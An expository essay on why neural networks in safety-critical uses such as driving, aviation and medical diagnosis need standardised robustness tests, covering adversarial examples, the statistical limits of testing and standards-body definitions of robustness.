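# Standardised robustness tests for neural networks in safety-critical use

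## What robustness means and why ordinary software testing does not show it

Robustness testing measures whether a neural network keeps performing well when its inputs or working conditions change. This matters most in safety-critical uses, such as steering a car or warning a pilot about another aircraft, where a wrong output can lead to injury, death or comparable harm. Ordinary software has done jobs like these for decades, and engineers have well-established ways of checking it. Those methods rely on features of ordinary programs that neural networks lack, which is why separate robustness tests exist.

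### What a deep neural network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It takes in numbers and produces numbers. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels enters as 10,000 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and the output might be a score for "pedestrian" or a steering angle. Between input and output are layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a constant, the weight of that connection, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum (a common one replaces negative sums with zero). The result goes to the next layer. A network with several such layers is called "deep". According to *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), the first layers of a typical image classifier detect edges and colours, and the last ones combine these into noses, wheels or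 headlights.

Developers set the weights by training the network rather than by writing them by hand. They collect examples labelled with the right answers, called the training data, and run an algorithm that compares the network's outputs with those answers. The algorithm adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this process until the errors on the training data are small.

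Developers hold some examples back to check how well the network does on data it was not trained on. Test data, as defined in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), must not overlap with the data that developers used to train the network or to choose between candidate versions of it. The network's test accuracy is the share of test examples that it classifies correctly. Test accuracy is a fair guide to performance on new data only if the new data resemble the test data. Developers often split one collection at random, so the test images come from the same cameras, places and weather as the training images.

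### Robustness and the properties around it

*Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines robustness as the "ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance ...". A note extends the definition to hardware failure, though most of the document concerns changes in the input data.

No test can cover literally "any circumstances". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, uses the milder phrase "a variety of circumstances", and in practice testers begin by setting a robustness goal that specifies which changes count. A system can also "maintain its level" of performance when that level is poor. A detector that misses three in ten pedestrians in both sunshine and fog counts as robust, but it is too inaccurate to use on a road. Accuracy is how close the outputs are to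 the truth. NIST warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict, so developers cannot assume that work on one will improve the other.

Robustness has an older meaning in software engineering. SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, a systems engineering reference, gives one definition as the degree to which a system functions correctly despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". Testers of aircraft software still use the term in roughly this way when they feed a program invalid values to see whether it still works correctly. The inputs that cause problems for neural networks are mostly valid, such as a photograph of a foggy road.

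Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when those conditions change. A factory inspection camera that runs for years under the same lamps without a mistake is reliable, but it is not robust if it starts passing cracked parts when someone fits brighter bulbs.

Safety is a property of the whole system and its effects on people. A system with a fragile network can still be safe if a conventional program monitors the network's outputs and overrides the dangerous ones. Aviation researchers are pursuing such designs, though a literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) found that this monitoring meets only some certification objectives. A robust network can also be unsafe. If its developers never labelled people in wheelchairs as pedestrians, it may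 miss them as often in good weather as in bad. NIST partly combines robustness with safety by asking that a robust system also limit harm to people when it meets an unexpected setting, which the ISO/IEC definition does not require.

Security is protection against unauthorised access and use. Stealing a copy of a network's weights breaches its security but does not change its outputs, and a network that no attacker can reach may still fail in fog. Security and robustness overlap when an attacker tampers with the input to cause an error.

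### Deliberate alteration and ordinary change

Such tampering is one of the two broad sources of failure. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, consider an attacker who puts a specially designed sticker on a vehicle, causing another car's network to classify the vehicle as empty road. They rate the risk as high because, although the attacker has to get physically close, the outcome could be a crash. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the network gets it wrong. The sticker is visible, but many adversarial examples in the research literature differ from the original image by amounts that people cannot see.

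The other source is ordinary change, with no attacker involved. Pei and colleagues tested a driving network based on a design by the chip maker Nvidia. The network correctly chose to turn left when given an image of a road, but chose to turn right, into the guardrail, when given a slightly darker version of the same image. The researchers found this case with a search program, but a passing cloud can also darken a road.

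A perturbation is any change to an input, natural or deliberate, against which testers test a system. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. It affects the whole stream of data, not just one image, as when a network trained on summer roads is used in a snowy winter.

Neural networks that are vulnerable to accidental disturbances are often vulnerable to deliberate ones too. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that the same sensitivity to small perturbations causes accidents and can be exploited by attackers. They therefore combine two procedures that the car industry normally runs separately, one for hazards and one for threats.

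### How engineers check conventional safety software

Aviation has the most thoroughly documented method. Developers of aircraft software generally follow DO-178C, a guidance document that starts from written requirements. According to *DO-178C Guidance*, a summary by the testing company Rapita Systems, every piece of source code has to trace to a detailed requirement, each detailed requirement to a broader one, and so on up to the requirements for the whole system. Test cases also trace to requirements. An auditor can pick any line of the program and find the requirement it serves.

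The tests cannot try every input. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) wrote *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* for NASA about the previous edition of the guidance. They say that the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not work for software, and that drawing conclusions about software's quality without testing every possible input is "fraught with danger". Partly for this reason, the industry relies on code coverage, a measure of which parts of the program the tests have executed. Engineers first run the tests that come from the requirements, then look at the coverage. Code that no test has reached may point to a missing test, or it may be code that no requirement calls for.

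The usual test criterion for software on which lives depend is modified condition/decision coverage, a strict standard that requires testers to show that each condition in a decision affects the outcome by itself. NASA's *SWE-219* requires 100% coverage for all safety-critical software and gives the example of a rule that applies an emergency brake if the sensor reading is above a threshold and the override switch is off. Three tests are enough to cover every part of this decision. The brake must come on when the reading is high and the switch is off. It must release if the reading falls while the switch stays off, and also if the switch is turned on while the reading stays high.

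### Why the method transfers badly

When a neural network is required to "recognise a pedestrian", no line of code corresponds to that requirement. The program that runs the network consists of multiplications and additions, and the same program would recognise tumours if it loaded a different set of weights. The network's ability to detect pedestrians is spread over perhaps millions of weights, none of which can be traced to a sentence in the requirements.

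The aviation authorities have acknowledged the problem. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a report for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, according to which "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". The paper then treats networks in general as non-deterministic, which overstates the case, because a network with fixed weights will normally give the same output every time it receives the same image. The difficulty is that nobody can work out that output from the requirement. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) says more carefully that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, and that it cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it.

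Code coverage works even less well for neural networks. Pei and colleagues found that one randomly chosen input was enough to reach 100% code coverage for most of the networks they tested, because nearly all of the arithmetic runs for every image. They proposed counting neurons instead of lines of code, with a neuron counted as covered once some test input pushes its output above a chosen threshold. By that measure, the single input covered less than 10% of the network. But high neuron coverage is also easy to reach. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs, far too few to show that a car is safe to drive, brought neuron coverage close to 100%.

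Researchers have since proposed many refinements, but they all face an obstacle described in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026). A program has statements and branches that testers can count, but neuron outputs vary continuously and so have no natural units to count. Testers can divide the range of outputs into intervals, but the coverage figure then depends on where they set the boundaries.

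Testing also requires knowing the right answer for each input. The requirement gives the answer for the brake rule, but somebody has to look at a new photograph and decide. In some fields inspection is not enough. Pei and colleagues note that a security professional will struggle to tell whether a file is malicious without running it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lists this problem alongside the number of possible inputs and the lack of a dependable rule for when to stop testing.

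The most serious gap concerns inputs that lie between the tested ones. Conventional testers sort inputs into groups and assume that either all inputs in a group trigger a failure or none do. This assumption is sound for the brake rule, because two readings just below the threshold follow the same path through the code, so testing one is enough. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) observes that adversarial examples break the assumption, because two images that look identical can get different answers. An ordinary program may also misbehave for one exact value out of billions, and random tests would almost never find it. But a coverage report will list the faulty branch as never executed, which is not possible for a network because it has no such branch.

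### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much a tester can miss. Take the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the classifier has 10,000 inputs, one for each pixel of a 100 by 100 image, with brightness from 0 to 1. Some of its weights are 0.1 and the rest are -0.1. It reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero, and a certain image scores 3.

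Now suppose someone who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.01, which is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. They darken each pixel that has a positive weight and brighten each pixel that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but there are 10,000 pixels, so the total reduction is 10. The score drops from 3 to −7, and the model no longer detects the pedestrian.

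A tester who does not know the weights might choose the directions by tossing a coin for each pixel. About half of the changes then raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The shift averages zero and is typically 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, which moves the score from 3 to 2.9 or 3.1. In a million such trials the largest shift would be about 0.5, and the chance that a single trial moves the score by even 1 is below one in 10²¹. The tester would record a million passes and wrongly conclude that changes of this size are harmless.

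For n inputs with weights of size m, changing each input by ε changes the output by εmn in the worst case and typically by εm√n if the changes are random. The worst case is √n times as large, which is 100 times here and would be 1,000 times for a million-pixel image.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the formula for the worst case and tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% when each pixel was changed by 0.25 in the worst direction. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. The paper also tested whether random noise could replace worst-case changes in training. A multi-layer network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of the paper's adversarial examples. Networks trained with random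 noise of the same size misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, so the noise made hardly any difference.

Deep networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how far the linear example explains their failures. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are linear enough for it to apply, because designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) disputes this, arguing that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between two classes runs close to the data, however many inputs there are. The objection has some merit even for the classifier above, where a fall of 10 would not have changed the classification of an image that scored 50. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to a series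 of lower resolutions and attacked a range of networks at each one. They found that adversarial examples became steadily easier to construct as the number of pixels grew, but they leave open whether the cause lies in geometry and the data or in the design of the networks.

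## The argument that common tests would allow safety-critical use

Developers who cannot trace a network's behaviour to written requirements still have to convince somebody that it is safe to use. One proposal is a common robustness test, which every developer of a given kind of system would run in the same way. The case for it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Before a network enters a safety-critical use, a regulator, buyer or insurer needs evidence that they can accept.
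2. Accuracy on held-out test data is not that evidence.
3. Tests that each developer chooses are hard to compare, and a developer can easily choose ones that flatter the product.
4. A common method removes these defects.
5. So a common method would permit uses that are now blocked.

Levy and Perl (2026) defend a detailed version of this argument in *Bounding the Black Box*. In their scheme, a public authority first decides how often a system may fail and over what range of inputs. A statistical test then puts an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is no higher than the permitted rate.

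### How far the premises hold

The first premise fits the way governments now write rules for AI. Levy and Perl compare the approaches of the European Union, China and the United States. All three assume that somebody can assess a system's risk before release, but none sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk or names a method for measuring it. In the EU, according to legal research that Levy and Perl cite, providers largely certify their own compliance. A regulator may therefore ask for evidence but have no good way to judge it.

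Insurers are better placed because they can look at claims. The robotaxi company Waymo has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare its liability claims with those of human drivers. But claims exist only once the cars are on the road, so they can't help regulators decide whether to allow the first ones.

The second premise follows from how developers collect test data. If held-out images closely resemble the training images, a high score on them is weak evidence of how well the network will perform in fog or snow. ISO/IEC's 2021 report on neural networks makes the same distinction by tying robustness to performance on "atypical data" rather than the data expected in typical operation.

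An example supports the third premise. Suppose a company tests a pedestrian detector on 10,000 street images, of which 100 show a pedestrian. A detector that never reports a pedestrian gets 9,900 images right, so its accuracy is 99%. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on images with and without pedestrians, is 50%, no better than random guessing. ISO/IEC describes both metrics and more than twenty others, and warns that a badly chosen one can mislead.

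The choice of perturbation matters just as much. The linear classifier in the previous section would pass a test with random noise and fail one with worst-case changes of the same size. A developer could honestly publish the first result, since random noise is a natural choice for a test.

Premise 4 is the weakest. A common method makes results comparable, but developers can still train their networks to pass the test unless the tester keeps the test images secret or produces new ones each time. The test may also measure the wrong thing.

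Whether the conclusion is true depends on what "permit" means. If it means that any system that passes the test may go into use, the conclusion is too strong, because a robust network can still be unsafe. Levy and Perl do not claim this much for their own certificate, which does not cover fairness, explainability or any inputs beyond the tested range.

"Permit" could also mean that no system may go into use without the test. A law could make this true, and Levy and Perl want a publicly stated failure rate to be a precondition of deployment. But it is false today, because driverless taxis already carry passengers without such a test.

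The most modest version of the argument is that a common test would make approval cheaper and faster. An authority could reuse one test for many products, and developers would know in advance what they had to show. This claim about costs and delays is plausible, but checking it would require comparing approvals with and without a common test.

### Five things a standard can fix

A standard for a common test method can fix the terms, procedure, test material, metric and pass mark, or it can fix only some of these and leave the rest to the developer.

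| What the standard fixes | Example for a pedestrian detector | Premise it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | "Missed pedestrian" means the same in every report | 3, by making results comparable |
| Procedure | Developers state the goal and the pass mark before they run any test | 3, by making results harder to flatter |
| Test material | Every detector faces the same foggy images, which no developer has seen | 2, by replacing the developer's held-out data |
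| Metric | Every report gives the share of pedestrians missed | 3, by making results comparable |
| Pass mark | The detector may miss at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 | 1, by giving the regulator a yes or no |

Premise 4 holds only for what the standard covers. ISO/IEC's report defines terms and describes a six-step procedure in which testers state the robustness goals and metrics, plan the tests, run them, analyse the outcome, interpret it and decide whether the system met the objective. It lists metrics to choose from, gives little guidance on where test data should come from, and leaves thresholds to the user on the ground that evaluation is "case-specific". Two companies could therefore follow all six steps and publish results that are not comparable.

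The procedure also has a loophole. If a system misses its objective, the testers return to an earlier step, where they may "modify or add metrics". This makes sense for engineers who want to learn about their network, but a company that wants a pass could keep changing the metric until it gets one. This is hardly a flaw in the document, which is an overview of methods and sets no requirements, but a standard meant to satisfy a regulator would have to close the loophole.

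The pass mark is the only one of the five that engineers cannot calculate. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people will still die, because it also values being able to travel. Aviation's pass mark for its most critical functions is a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour. Levy and Perl argue that publishing the number reveals a value judgement that developers otherwise make without stating it. It also makes the certificate refutable, since anyone can repeat the test against the same number.

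### Why trial operation alone is not enough

Running the system under supervision until it has been shown to be safe would be simpler than using artificial tests, but it would take a long time.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

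(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails at most once in 1,000 trials. The claim holds only for conditions like those of the trials, and only if the trials are independent. Thirty frames from one second of video are closer to one independent trial than to thirty.

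The rule also gives the amount of testing that a target requires. To show a rate of at most one failure in a billion hours, a system must run for 3 billion hours without failing. That would take one system about 342,000 years of continuous running, or 10,000 systems about 34 years. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that they are no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, a figure found by dividing 3 by that rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

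That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If the cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, showing this with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the fleet. Measuring the death rate takes longer as the cars become safer. More common events need far less driving. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough, and for reported crashes, 1.6 million miles without one.

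Waymo has now come close to the first of these distances, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 for human drivers on comparable streets. This is strong evidence on serious injuries, but it does not settle Kalra and Paddock's question about deaths, because the category combines the two. Waymo also drove these miles while running a taxi service, so they could not inform the decision to start one. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had warned that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many autonomous vehicles were on the road.

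### Butler and Finelli on software that must almost never fail

Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter target. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, one copy of this system would run for 1,141,550 years before its first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies would run for 114 years before any of them failed. A flight computer handles about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, so the permitted failure rate per input is less than 3 in 10¹⁵.

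Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix errors as they appear and predict the reliability of the final version from the trend. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 errors to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

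The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on only about 3 inputs in 10¹². But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than would occur if the versions failed independently. Testing also cannot establish independence at the level required. If versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

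They describe the result as "a terrible bind", in which engineers must either settle for a reliability low enough to measure or give up measuring it by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for software at the highest safety level, while another part accepts that very high reliability is very difficult to show in this way.

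Aviation took the second option for ordinary software, relying on traced requirements and code coverage, but these methods transfer badly to neural networks.

### What a robustness test can add

The 3/n rule also limits robustness tests. A network that classifies 10,000 foggy images without an error may still fail on 3 in 10,000 similar images. Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an emergency braking system and a pass mark of one failure in a billion hours, and they note that a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of samples needed. They do not calculate that number for the braking system, but for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence it is about 2 × 10¹⁸, more than any developer could collect. They present the braking example as a proof of concept and leave a trial on a real system to future work.

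Tests are more useful for rare conditions. Levy and Perl suggest dividing the permitted failure rate among conditions according to how often each one occurs. Say the total is one failure per million hours, and take three conditions with invented numbers:

- Low sun occurs in 10% of hours. A limit of 2 failures per million such hours adds 0.2 to the total.
- A scratched lens occurs in 1% of hours. A limit of 30 per million adds 0.3.
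- Electronic noise in the camera is always present. A limit of 0.5 per million adds 0.5.

By the 3/n rule, the limit for scratched lenses requires 100,000 hours with a scratched lens and no failure. Cars in ordinary traffic would have to drive 10 million hours to accumulate that many hours with a scratched lens. A tester can avoid the extra driving by adding scratches to recorded video, as long as the artificial scratches affect the network as real ones do. This method does not reduce the 6 million hours required for the noise.

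Tests can also run faster than real time, though how much this helps depends on the use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system takes one input an hour and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, reaching the aviation target would take about 32 years of testing, compared with more than a million years for a flight computer. Many machines could share that work, but somebody would have to know the right answer to each of 10 billion inputs. For a network that reads medical scans, testers would run out of labelled scans long before they ran out of computing time.

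A robustness test can therefore realistically support only a moderate claim about a difficult condition, such as "misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in fog of this density". Developers then have to combine such claims with evidence about monitors, brakes and human supervision in an assurance case, a structured argument that the whole system is safe enough for a stated use. If they multiply small failure probabilities in that argument, they assume that the parts fail independently, and Butler and Finelli's warning applies again.

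### Three objections and the replies to them

A test can make an unsafe system look safe. Levy and Perl cite experiments by Stanovsky and colleagues in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases after trivial changes to the wording. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that approval based on benchmarks will "falsely certify unsafe systems". Levy and Perl concede that their own certificate could show compliance with "a flawed metric" if the authority chose an unrealistic range of inputs. In research on altered images, published defences passed their authors' tests and later failed under common attacks. A mistake in a shared test can also affect every manufacturer. If the test's artificial fog is unlike real fog, for example, all their cars may pass it and then fail in the same weather.

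Defenders of common tests can reply that private tests have the same weaknesses and that fewer people get to see them. Outsiders can examine a published test, find flaws such as unrealistic fog and press for a correction. This is a good reason to prefer a common test to a private one, but the objection still defeats the claim that a pass proves safety.

Another worry is that a standard written too early will commit users to a poor method. ISO/IEC itself calls the robustness of neural networks "an open area of research". If a law refers to a particular test that researchers later discredit, companies will keep designing their networks to pass that test until the law changes.

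Kalra and Paddock want regulators to plan for revision from the start by gathering evidence through pilot studies, reviewing it on a schedule and changing the safety requirements accordingly. Their figures show why a pass mark needs to change over time. American drivers caused 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013, so a car that only matched the 1994 rate would be less safe than the average driver in 2013. Terms and procedures are likely to need revision less often than test material and metrics, which suggests standardising them first. However, results from different editions of a test may no longer be comparable.

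Waiting for a better method also has drawbacks. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, point out that people who consider only how safe automated vehicles are when they first go on sale miss a trade-off, since smaller short-term risks may lead to larger gains later.

The third objection is that companies have already put neural networks into safety-critical use without a common robustness test. Before releasing a version of its system, Waymo completes a safety case, its own form of assurance case, to decide whether that version is "safe enough". So a common test is unnecessary in practice, at least for a company that can build such a case and persuade the authorities to let it operate.

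Experience with Waymo's crash data nevertheless supports the third premise. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would typically report to the police. These figures are compatible because they cover different kinds of crashes, but readers would get different impressions of the same fleet depending on which one they saw. Researchers have responded by agreeing on a checklist for such comparisons, which Waymo says is becoming an international standard.

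The record also covers only some driving conditions. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo notes that none of the cities in its data gets much snow. The 271 million miles driven in warmer places cannot show that the cars are safe in snow, so Waymo would need other evidence before first sending driverless cars into a snowy winter.

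## Setting a robustness goal for a particular use

A robustness goal specifies what must stay stable, under which changes, in which domain of use, and within what tolerance. A claim of robustness cannot be tested unless it specifies all four. For example, a driving system can cope well with rain and badly with snow, so a regulator learns very little from the bare claim that "this network is robust".

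### The four parts

Most of this structure comes from Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of how machine-learning researchers use the word "robustness". They call the thing that must stay stable the target and the thing that changes the modifier. The target T is robust if

d(T, T(m)) ≤ α for every m in D

Here T(m) is the target when the modifier has the value m, d measures how much the target changes, α is the tolerance, and D is the set of modifier values the goal covers. For example, if T is a detector's accuracy in clear air and D is a range of fog densities, the accuracy must not fall by more than α at any density in that range.

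The words "for every" make this a strict condition. A single fog density at which accuracy collapses makes the claim false, even if such fog is very rare. A failure rate like the one Levy and Perl propose weights each condition by how often it occurs, so it can be low even when the network fails disastrously in a rare condition. A test can only sample the range, so a pass is evidence for the claim but does not prove it.

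D also needs limits. Freiesleben and Grote cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that every model performs badly on some possible data. The tolerance depends on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less change in a network that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

They call D the "domain", which can be confusing because standards bodies use that word for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A robustness goal needs to specify both D and those conditions. ISO (2025), in a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks, gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise is a difficult condition within its domain of use. Buyers may also want to know how well the system handles Austrian German, which is outside that domain.

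The mix of inputs also matters. Suppose the recogniser gets 95% of men's words right and 85% of women's. Its accuracy is 90% with equal numbers of men and women, but falls to 87% in an office where 80% of the speakers are women, even though the recordings are no harder to understand.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) turns this analysis into practical advice for developers who must comply with EU law. The researchers ask "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The first question calls for a measure of performance, and the right measure depends on which errors do harm. A filter that selects videos for children should reject some harmless ones if that keeps the harmful ones out. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alarms. In either case, a test of overall accuracy could miss the error that matters.

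What a neural network must be robust to depends on its use, its data and the model's design. An attack on the input is a serious concern for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. Blur and bad weather affect images, while typing errors and changes of style affect text. Batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, raises accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

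### Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

Standards bodies distinguish four properties that "stay stable" can refer to. Stability, in ISO's draft, means that the output does not change at all under the specified perturbations. It suits networks that sort inputs into categories. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for the supervision of AI, gives the example of a photograph that a network correctly labels "car". A stability requirement might be that rotating the photograph by 5 degrees does not change the label.

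An insulin pump needs something else. Its dose ought to change when the patient's blood sugar changes, so a pump that always gave the same dose would be perfectly stable and could kill. The relevant property is sensitivity, which concerns how far the output moves when the input varies. For an AI-controlled pump, AESIA requires the dose to stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits. A tester could add realistic errors to the glucose readings and check both that the dose never leaves those limits and that a small error never causes a large jump. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for something unrelated, the share of ill patients that a test detects.)

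The boundary between sensitivity and stability is not settled. AESIA describes testing a system that looks for false reports by randomly replacing 5% of the words in a report and checking whether the system still responds in the same way. AESIA treats this as a sensitivity test, but under ISO's definitions, requiring the category to stay the same is a stability requirement. A goal should therefore state the required behaviour and not rely on the property's name.

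Relevance concerns which parts of the input influence the output. Freiesleben and Grote mention a network that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by using hooks at the edges of the images. Such a network could give stable answers in the hospital that supplied its training data and fail in another. Testers look for this fault with techniques that estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the result. ISO warns that each analysis holds for only one input and that a person has to judge whether the influence is acceptable, so generalising from a few images to a whole domain is hard.

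Reachability applies to systems that act repeatedly and whose actions affect their next input. The tester asks whether a sequence of decisions can lead to a state that the system must avoid, such as a car leaving its lane. For example, a steering network might make ten decisions a second, each of which moves the car 2 centimetres too far to the right. Each decision might pass a test on single images, but after five seconds the car would be a metre off course. The number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length, and ISO would use statistical tests of reachability only where the range of outputs is small enough to cover.

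### Two medical classifiers

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies with completely different robustness tests, although both used convolutional networks, a standard design for images, to recognise disease in medical images. Both also measured the result by AUROC, which for a yes-or-no diagnosis is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random image with the disease than to a random image without it. A perfect network has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

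Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, trained a network to tell three types of kidney cancer apart on microscope slides from 897 patients and tested it on slides from 249 patients in Aachen. They then attacked the test images at three strengths. Even the strongest attack was more than 100 times weaker than the level at which human observers began to notice the changes.

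| Attack strength | AUROC | Performance drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.960 | – |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.041 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.211 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.531 |

The other study, by Sathitratanacheewin and colleagues, was on detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays and involved no attacker. They trained a network on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on other images from Shenzhen and on a collection from the United States. According to *Generalization Challenges in Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis Detection from Chest X-rays*, its score fell from 0.85 to 0.70.

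The researchers chose different tests because they were asking different questions, one about tampering and the other about moving a network to a new country, not because they used different types of image. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports that small deliberate changes easily mislead conventionally trained networks for chest X-rays too. The kidney study could also have measured a drop in performance between hospitals, since its training slides and its Aachen slides came from different sources. But its baseline of 0.960 already comes from Aachen, so the table shows only the effect of the attacks.

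Comparing the drop of 0.15 for tuberculosis with the drop of 0.531 for kidney cancer therefore cannot show which network is more robust. The tuberculosis figure is also hard to interpret by itself. Tamponi and colleagues describe the Chinese images as showing confirmed tuberculosis, and the American ones as showing features associated with it, in a collection that also contains other lung abnormalities. Part of the drop may come from this change in what counts as a correct answer rather than from differences between the patients or the machines. Defining a correct answer for both countries in advance, as part of the robustness goal, would have exposed this problem.

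The kidney figures show how much the result depends on the tolerance and the perturbation budget, which is the largest change the test allows. With a tolerance of 0.05, the network passes at the weakest attack strength and fails at the next. Somebody has to choose the tolerance and the budget by considering who could tamper with a slide, how much they could change it, and what a wrong diagnosis would do to the patient.

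The choice of model also affects the result. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested a vision transformer too, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches, and its score fell only from 0.958 to 0.827 under the strongest of the three attacks. They concluded that pathology should rely on such models for inherent protection. That advice now looks too optimistic, because *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (2026) describes attacks that exploit the mechanism transformers use to relate distant parts of an image.

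### When a network is too stable

Stability alone is easy to achieve. No perturbation can change the output of a classifier that gives the same answer to every input, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, but such a classifier is useless. A network should change its answer when the true answer changes, and researchers call failure to do so excessive invariance.

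*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by the same lead author, shows how severe this failure can be. The researchers built an image classifier that can also run in reverse. They took the internal numbers that determine the network's answer from a first photograph, combined them with the remaining numbers from a second, and ran the network in reverse to produce an image. The image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as the first. A search method produced nearly the same effect in a network of ordinary design. A camera is unlikely to record such artificial images, but they show that a network can reach high accuracy while ignoring most of what a person would use to recognise the object.

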